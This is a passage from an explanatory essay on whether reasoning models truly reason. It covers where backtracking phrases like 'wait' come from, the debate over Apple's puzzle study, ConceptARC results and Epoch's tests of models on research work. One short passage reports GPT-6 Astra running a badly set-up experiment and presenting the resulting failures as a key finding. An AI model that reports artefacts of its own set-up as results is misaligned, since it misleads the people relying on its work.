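A DeepSeek model squares both sides of an equation twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. Later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts over. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as evidence that a model with the right incentives will develop strategies nobody taught it.

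The published excerpt is weak evidence for that. The algebra before the interruption is correct, and the algebra after it repeats the same first step. The excerpt ends before the reader can tell whether the model found anything by rechecking.

Counts from the whole training run are more informative. Three people chose ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped then, so the higher limit may explain some of the sudden rise.

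*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's responses to a set of mathematics problems were about eight times as long as its base model's. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per response, those words may not have become a larger share of the text.

Liu and colleagues also looked for such words in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. Other groups had already found them in other base models. DeepSeek-V3-Base's responses to 500 problems included "Aha!", "wait" and "Let's check if we made an error." In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, as people do in online chats, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows.

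Liu and colleagues found some reflection in nearly all of the six base models they tested, though the phrasing varied by model family. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen models more often used phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "double-check". Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' training texts differed, as one would expect if the phrases were copied. They counted a question if any of eight responses contained reflection, so their result shows that base models can reflect, but not that they often do. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behaviour more common.

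The base model may have copied other models as well as people. DeepSeek says that it trained the model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

A model can also learn to correct itself without sounding human. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1's training in which the model developed complex self-correction but never wrote anything like "Wait, wait."

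R1-Zero's traces may also have grown partly because of the training formula. Liu and colleagues found that a widely used version of it divides each answer's score by the answer's length. A wrong answer that scores −0.6 gets −0.0006 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00006 if it has 10,000. Training therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing.

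### Four useful habits

If reinforcement learning depends on habits a model already has, it should work better on some base models than on others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training on Countdown, a number puzzle, to two models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

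The researchers looked for four behaviours that skilled human problem solvers also show. In the puzzle of making 59 from 2, 5, 9 and 30, they might look like this:

- **Verification**, or checking a result: "25 × 2 is 50, and 50 + 9 is 59, which is the target."
- **Backtracking**, or dropping an approach that fails: "Starting with 30 × 2 doesn't work, so I'll try 30 − 5."
- **Subgoal setting**, or breaking the problem into parts: "First I'll try to make 50."
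- **Backward chaining**, or working back from the goal: "59 − 9 is 50, so I need to make 50 from 2, 5 and 30."

Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama before training began. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

To test whether this difference mattered, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. It improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples with empty traces or meaningless filler left it at 30–35%, so extra text alone didn't help.

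Wrong examples could work because reinforcement learning then taught the model to reach correct answers. A model that tries something, checks it and tries again will sometimes hit the target, and training favours the attempts that do. The success of wrong examples doesn't show that false statements in a trace are harmless, because a Countdown attempt can miss its target even when all its arithmetic is right, like the dead end that starts with 30 × 2.

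When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But each of those last two persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking. A habit may persist because it helps, or because it tends to appear in the same attempts as another habit that helps.

Qwen's wording changed too. Early on it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without remarking on them. If the human-sounding comments had raised its score, training should have kept them.

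Gandhi and colleagues then tested whether Llama could learn the habits from web text. They found that backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical text. They gathered documents that contained the behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. A control version of Llama, trained on documents with few of these behaviours, improved little. This is the best evidence that habits from human writing can become useful through reward, although Llama learned them from Qwen's rewrites rather than directly from people.

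### Learning from mistakes

Researchers were already training models on failed attempts before reasoning models appeared. For *Stream of Search (SoS)* in 2024, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on records of searches, only 57% of which found a solution, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The model was still 25% more accurate than one trained only on the best route to each answer. After further training, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

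The model was trained from scratch on records that programs generated, so it had no human behavior to imitate. A model can therefore learn to backtrack without copying people. It did copy the programs, however, and the later study that compared one long search with many short ones found that such models copy a program's wasted effort as well as its method.

*Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2 (2024), applied a similar idea to school-level word problems. The researchers planted wrong steps in the worked solutions used for training, each followed immediately by its correction. Models trained on these solutions were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, and they mostly did not learn to make the mistakes themselves. In one version, with retries planted at a rate of 0.5, the models' correct solutions averaged 0.05 or fewer unnecessary quantities on most sets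 of problems.

Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) suggests why corrections might teach models more than wording. Many of the models' mistakes were systematic. The models' internal states wrongly marked a quantity as needed or ready to calculate, and researchers could sometimes detect this before the model wrote its first step. Because these mistakes begin in the hidden computation, a model has to change more than its phrasing to learn to avoid them.

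### Copying another model

DeepSeek gave R1 its conversational style by having people rewrite some of the traces from R1-Zero, which usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

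Training on the copied traces also made the base model much more capable. After fine-tuning on a few thousand restyled examples, it scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, whereas R1-Zero had started from 15.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the fine-tuned model's score to 74.0%.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from another model's traces by damaging the traces in different ways before training. They used 4,618 traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to fine-tune an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Some changes affected the content of individual steps and others how the steps fitted together. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests.

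| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Unchanged | 66.3 |
| Only traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| "Wait" and similar wording removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

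(The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.)

The small differences mean little, since the AIME has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. But the model clearly benefited from traces full of false arithmetic and got almost nothing from correct steps in the wrong order. It could already do arithmetic, so it didn't have to learn that from the examples. It could still learn from them when to check a result and when to try something else, but only if the steps were in a sensible order.

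After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. It had learned to sound like a reasoning model, as Kambhampati would predict, but was hardly better at mathematics. The model trained without such words did much better, so most of the benefit can be learned without them.

Training on steps from other problems made the model worse than no fine-tuning, unlike the small maze models, which did well after training on swapped traces. Training on the final write-ups alone also made it worse, even though they were correct and explained every step. Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see examples of handling mistakes and dead ends. That may be right, but deleting steps also made its responses much shorter, which could have lowered its accuracy by itself.

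The claim in the paper's subtitle that "structure, not content" is what matters goes too far. Replacing every digit with a random one destroyed the model's ability, even though the steps stayed in order. Enough of the content has to be right for the model to keep using the arithmetic it has already learned.

### Reward and imitation compared

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, compared imitation and reward directly. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, so it had already learned to backtrack by copying. They trained one version by reinforcement learning on quantum field theory problems and fine-tuned another on successful traces that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for the same problems. Each version then made 100 attempts at each of 80 new problems, and a program counted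 phrases such as "Let me recalculate".

| | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts correct | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Backtracks per correct attempt | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Backtracks per wrong attempt | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Backtracks per attempt overall | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Tokens per attempt | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |

Reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged, but more of it occurred in successful attempts. Woodward and colleagues conclude that reward moved backtracking to problems the model could solve. Supervised fine-tuning reduced backtracking everywhere, even though the traces grew longer. They attribute the added length to the model copying its teacher's wordiness.

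A higher success rate may explain much of the apparent move. After reinforcement learning, about 15 more attempts in every 100 succeeded. If those were typical of the attempts that used to fail, they would average about 31 backtracks each. Counting them as successes would raise the average for correct attempts from 12.9 to 17.9 even if the model backtracked exactly as before, which would account for about two-thirds of the increase. Correct attempts also became longer, and the number of backtracks per 1,000 tokens barely changed (3.6 before training and 3.8 after).

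The effect of imitation is harder to dismiss. Backtracks per 1,000 tokens fell from 3.4 to 1.7. Some of this drop could be a change of vocabulary, since a new teacher may signal backtracking with phrases that the program didn't count. But the fine-tuned model also solved the most problems of this kind, so the extra backtracking in the other versions evidently wasn't necessary for success.

On problems adapted from other sources, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning. It raised accuracy from 19.1% to 25.0% on problems from research papers and from 8.8% to 14.4% on problems from textbooks and lecture notes. The fine-tuned model reached 19.5% and 10.1%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning refines a model's own way of working instead of replacing it with somebody else's, as imitation does. Another is that reinforcement learning improved the model's physics. On the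 20 problems where it helped most, the number of factual mistakes per wrong attempt fell by 37%, while mathematical and logical errors stayed about as common.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

If base models already backtrack, reinforcement learning may only make them do more reliably what they could sometimes do before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made the best-known case for this view. It compares models before and after training by letting them make many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

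pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, since its chance of solving each one is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99%. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and reduces its chance on the second to zero. The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but it will never solve the second problem, however many attempts it makes.

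The study found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on, and that the trained model solved problems in ways the base model already did. By contrast, fine-tuning on another model's traces could add new patterns of reasoning.

DeepSeek's scoring formula shows why a limit might exist. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each reward equals the average, so every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to a range of base models, likewise found that training fails if the problems are too hard for the model to explore.

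Later papers look for ways past this limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training gets no signal from the problems that require new patterns of reasoning. It argues that training needs outside structure and proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can already produce new abilities, because a model can improve on small tasks it is able to solve and then combine them into long solutions that the base model never produced.

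If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a trillion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will succeed about once in 68 attempts. The model could then solve a problem that was previously out of reach without having learned any new kind of step.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it could already produce any solution. Whether the base model "had" a solution depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Training could simply draw out an ability that succeeds once in 50 attempts, but not one that succeeds once in a trillion.

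Other results don't clearly favor either side. In the physics experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the synthetic problems by 14.7 percentage points, but it raised the chance of at least one success in five attempts by only 6 points. This looks more like solving the same problems more reliably than solving new ones. On the problems from research papers, however, the two figures rose by similar amounts (5.9 and 6.8 points).

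Copying another model's traces doesn't always add something new either. Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the originals on olympiad problems and found that fine-tuning on R1's traces gave about the same accuracy as letting the original model make between 2 and 16 attempts and keeping the best one. Much of the improvement could have come from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

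Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, it can still improve the model's reasoning. Schoenfeld's mathematician succeeded by choosing better among his ideas, not by knowing more. A model that used to find the right approach once in 50 attempts and now usually pursues it has improved in a similar way.

### Whether the origin matters

Kempt and Lavie point out that people also learn to reason by imitation. Schoenfeld's students learned to question their own approach partly from the questions he asked them in class. If they later asked themselves the same questions, it would be odd to deny that they were reasoning just because they had picked up the habit from him.

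The origin of backtracking does matter as evidence. If a model that had never read human writing wrote "wait", imitation of people couldn't explain it. But base models write "wait" before anyone rewards them for correct answers, so the word alone is little evidence that a model has noticed a mistake. This weakens one argument that models reason, but it doesn't show that they don't.

The kind of training also affects how useful a model's backtracking is likely to be. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy pointless second thoughts along with useful ones. Reinforcement learning favors habits that lead to correct answers, but it also rewards useless rechecking in attempts that succeed. A pupil who copies a teacher's "let me check that" usually gets more specific feedback, because the teacher can point out what the check missed.

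Still, a habit's origin can't show whether it helps a model reason. Li and colleagues' models learned from the same teacher, by the same method and from traces with many of the same steps. One improved from 54% to 66% on the mathematics tests, while the other began its answers with "Wait" before it had anything to reconsider.

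## Whether the ability holds on unfamiliar problems

A model that has only learned what worked solutions look like should do badly on a problem unlike any it has seen, because it has nothing suitable to imitate. A model with a general procedure should still be able to use it. Testing a model on unfamiliar problems can therefore help distinguish the two in a way that knowing how it picked up a habit can't.

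Success on unfamiliar problems is stronger evidence for reasoning than failure is against it. Imitation can't easily explain how a model solves a truly new problem, but a model can fail for many reasons. It may lack a fact, run out of space, or make a mistake on the 200th step of a procedure it understands.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Problems can be new in different ways. A particular multiplication of two long numbers may never have appeared in print, although the method has appeared many times. The disguised Blocks World puzzles kept the rules but changed the names. Other tests change the rules or require more steps than any example in the training data.

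Outsiders usually can't tell how new a problem is to a commercial model, because companies train on much of the public internet and don't publish the data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compares scores on the AIME mathematics exam. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but models scored lower. The 2024 questions may have been in the models' training data.

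Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training their own models on data they control, but those models are usually small. They can also test existing models on newly invented problems, though the training data may still have contained similar ones.

### Shifting letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, the Arizona State University paper that Goedecke accused of comparing models with a reasoner who doesn't exist. The models learned two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem names two operations to apply in order. The trace gives the string after the first operation, and the answer is the string after the second.

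The researchers then changed the task, the length or the format. When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the model got everything right. In a harder test, they trained it on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. It had practised this operation as both a first and a second step. The model wrote the correct trace every time but gave the correct answer only 0.01% of the time.

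Another model had only seen the alphabet shift followed by the move to the end. Asked for the reverse order, it got every answer right and every trace wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order:

- APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN
- APPLE → PPLEA → CCYRN

The model had evidently written out the order it knew, and its answers were right only because the order didn't matter.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. They failed too when a problem needed a number of steps not found in their training data. Stray symbols in the question lowered accuracy, mostly when they fell among the letters or the names of the operations. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning is "a brittle mirage".

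Some of these tests were unfair. In the most extreme one, the model trained only on the alphabet shift and then had to move letters to the end. It scored zero, but a person would have too, because the training data included nothing about the second operation. Replacing a letter in the question with a meaningless symbol changes the problem, so a wrong answer there isn't surprising either. The test on a new pair of familiar operations is much fairer, and the model's failure on it is evidence against its having learned a general procedure. However, the model quickly learned the pair when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples showed it, so it may already have learned most of what it needed before fine-tuning.

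The paper also offers a theorem, which limits how much worse a model can do on new problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one problem, *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the limit doesn't hold. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they don't overlap. With no overlap, the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error, so the theorem doesn't restrict the error on completely new problems. A model with a perfectly general procedure would satisfy it too.

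Goedecke objects that the task leaves no room for backtracking, because the model only carries out named operations in a fixed order. The objection is fair, since the experiment tests whether a model can combine steps and can't show whether trying and correcting would help it with unfamiliar problems. He also thinks that reasoning probably requires human language, but this is harder to defend because the Stream of Search model learned backtracking from the records of search programs.

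His other objection is that the model, with about 600,000 parameters, is too small. He argues that nobody could have built a reasoning model even on GPT-3.5, which was far larger, because it couldn't track several possible solutions at once. The current version of the paper partly addresses this. Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned two existing models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The performance of all of them fell in much the same way as problems became less like the training data. But the larger models were doing the same letter-shifting tasks, so their size gave them no more opportunity to switch to a different approach partway through.

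Narrow training may explain more of the failure than model size does. Training only on four-letter strings gives a model no evidence that other lengths are possible. At least when trained on a range of lengths, small models can go beyond those lengths, as Puduppully and colleagues' models did on word problems.

The Arizona State researchers also gave an example from a commercial model, a version of Google's Gemini. When asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, it worked out that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the question correctly. Leap years are a familiar topic, so the example is weak evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems.

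### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues tested commercial models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move:

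moves needed for *n* disks = 2*ⁿ* − 1

Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The fourth puzzle is Blocks World.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model scored close to zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, their traces became shorter, although they were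 well below their length limit.

The researchers extracted and checked every solution that Claude tried in its traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early, then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late. On the largest puzzles, it never found the right one and often stayed with an early mistake. The results on medium-sized puzzles fit the view that reasoning proceeds through failed attempts, but the extra attempts on easy puzzles look more like rumination.

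When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers take this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps.

### The replies to Apple

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says was mostly written by Claude Opus. Lawsen found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people have no solution, yet the study had counted these cases as failures. Apple's researchers have since limited their results to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

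Lawsen also argues that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about 10 tokens a move, a model with 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen concedes that most models failed at fewer than nine disks, but suggests that they cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

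A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Some attempts may have ended that way, but saving space doesn't explain the errors that Apple's researchers report. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within the first 100 or so of 1,023.

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They did this very accurately in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials, so they evidently knew the method. Apple's researchers reply that standard programs for these puzzles were probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can work out the steps.

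They are probably right, but the same point weakens their Tower of Hanoi result. If models have seen the solution many times, the puzzle is familiar, and failing to write out hundreds of moves is weak evidence of how they handle new problems.

### Slips in a long procedure

Working out what to do is different from doing it hundreds of times without a slip. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi would fall like this:

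| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model is equally good at every move. Lawsen makes a similar calculation for tokens but denies that it sets a fundamental limit, because models can detect their own limitations and adapt to them.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found roughly this pattern on simpler tasks, such as adding a list of numbers. They tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Accuracy fell approximately exponentially as the list grew, in proportion to

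e^(−*n*/ν)

where *n* is the length of the list and ν is how far a model gets before its accuracy drops substantially. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If accuracy starts near 100% and falls toward zero, the smallest model would add 50 numbers correctly about 15% of the time, and the largest about 87%. Both models know how to add. The larger one can keep going for longer.

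Slips would also explain why supplying the method didn't help in Apple's experiment. If a model already has the method but can't follow it accurately for long enough, instructions won't help much. The slips don't seem to come mainly from randomness in how a model picks its words. When Apple's researchers removed that randomness from R1, it failed at eight disks, where it had previously solved 18% of the puzzles.

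But a constant rate of slips can't explain all the errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle after about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. If so, the model's accuracy depended more on familiarity than on length, as the imitation view predicts.

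River Crossing is also harder than the Tower of Hanoi because each crossing requires choosing passengers and checking who will be left together on both banks, whereas each Tower of Hanoi move follows almost automatically from the last. This makes River Crossing a better test of reasoning, and the 2025 models did badly on it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He gave no figures, and his remark that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results suggests he didn't know of a published rerun. His claim is plausible, given how much models have improved since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kambhampati agrees that newer models seem to get further, but he thinks Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", the limit of their training and their ability to follow steps, and that more examples and better reward signals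 have since extended it. In his view, the models usually haven't learned the underlying algorithm.

A model's rate of mistakes per move would be more useful for settling this disagreement than its success on a larger Tower of Hanoi, which both explanations allow for. If the model applies a rule, the rate should be about the same in large puzzles as in small ones, but if it relies on examples, the rate should rise once the puzzle is larger than those it trained on. Researchers could measure this in a puzzle with newly invented rules. The explanation may matter less in practice. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not they call that reasoning.

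### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles that use small coloured grids and rarely require long procedures. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers gave each puzzle its own rule but built them all around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state the rule as well as give the finished grid (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*).

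OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of 480 grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong, or that fit the examples without capturing the intended idea. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids.

The models received each puzzle grid as a table of numbers, with a number for each colour. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 listed the least common numbers in order and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

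Gemini found these shortcuts through a kind of inference, not just recall, because it looked at new examples and found a pattern that explained all of them. Its mistake was treating the numbers that stood for colours as meaningful. People saw pictures, so they couldn't make this mistake. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts. The study is better evidence that a correct answer can hide a rule that won't carry over to new cases than that models don't reason.

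Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the grids as pictures instead of numbers, only 29.2% of its answer grids were right, but 40.0% of its rules captured the intended idea. It often found the right rule but couldn't read or draw the grid accurately.

The more recent *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that the models can't have seen before. A program generated 1,600 puzzles around the same concepts, with ten test grids each. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that had found a general rule and could apply it accurately should usually get all ten. If Qwen3.5-27B instead had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The models therefore probably had a reliable rule for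 some puzzles and a partial or badly executed one for many others.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar states even when their rules and scenes differed. The states grouped the puzzles less clearly by the designers' concepts. This supports the view that a model's hidden computation can contain general ideas, though not always the ones people would use.

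Newer commercial models do far better on puzzles of this type. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later series of interactive puzzles. The software company MindStudio notes that Astra used an adapter that kept its reasoning between steps, which the older models in OpenAI's comparison didn't have. It also reports that ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. The score makes it hard to argue that models can't handle new puzzles at all, but it doesn't show what rules the model used, which was the Santa Fe group's concern.

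### Research tasks

New mathematical results are a stronger test, because a model can't have copied a proof that didn't exist. Models have done less well on another test, ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

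GPT-6 Astra made a mistake similar to the one at issue in the dispute over Apple's puzzles. It ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The high failure rate was a reason to check the set-up, and checking would probably have revealed the cause.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard for employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This is surprising because these models are known for reconsidering their answers, and it suggests that the habit of trying another approach doesn't automatically carry over from mathematics to research.

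Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch asked models to find a new way of training AI that would match the gains from a recent paper. The paper was not in the models' training data. Their best efforts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is very demanding, though, because the paper was a success that its authors had chosen to publish. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have fallen short, and the early results cover only one technique.

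Training may explain why the models backtrack so much in mathematics and so little in research. A program can check a mathematical answer, so reinforcement learning can reward an attempt that goes wrong and recovers. Judging a research plan automatically is much harder. Kambhampati also attributes the models' steady progress in mathematics and coding to the ease of checking answers there. If this is right, the models have learned to reconsider mainly in the kinds of work where training rewarded it. But people have to learn to reconsider too, as Schoenfeld's students did in his course.

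## The failed attempts behind a new mathematical proof

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about a problem he posed in 1946. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no outside program to direct its search. Along with the proof, OpenAI published an edited version of the model's trace, which includes many ideas that failed.

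### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains how Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point has a neighbour one unit away at five steps across, and another at three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Away from the edges, each point now has 12 such neighbours instead of 4. At a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, but as the spacing shrinks, more of these positions fall outside the grid. A 16-by-16 grid has 480 pairs of points one unit apart at a spacing of 1, 976 at 1/5 and 912 at 1/√65.

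With the best spacing for each size of grid, the number of pairs grows like

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. Since log log *n* keeps growing, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and for 80 years most mathematicians agreed. The model proved that some arrangements reach *n*^(1+δ), where δ is a fixed number above zero, for arbitrarily large *n*.

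Erdős's grid works because of how numbers factor. Write the point *a* steps across and *b* steps up as *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes then split into two mirror-image factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin:

- (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*
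- (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

There are four ways to choose the factors, and quarter-turns of each result give the 16 neighbours. Every further prime doubles the number of neighbours. But Erdős had to use larger and larger primes, which require larger grids, so each doubling takes more points than the last.

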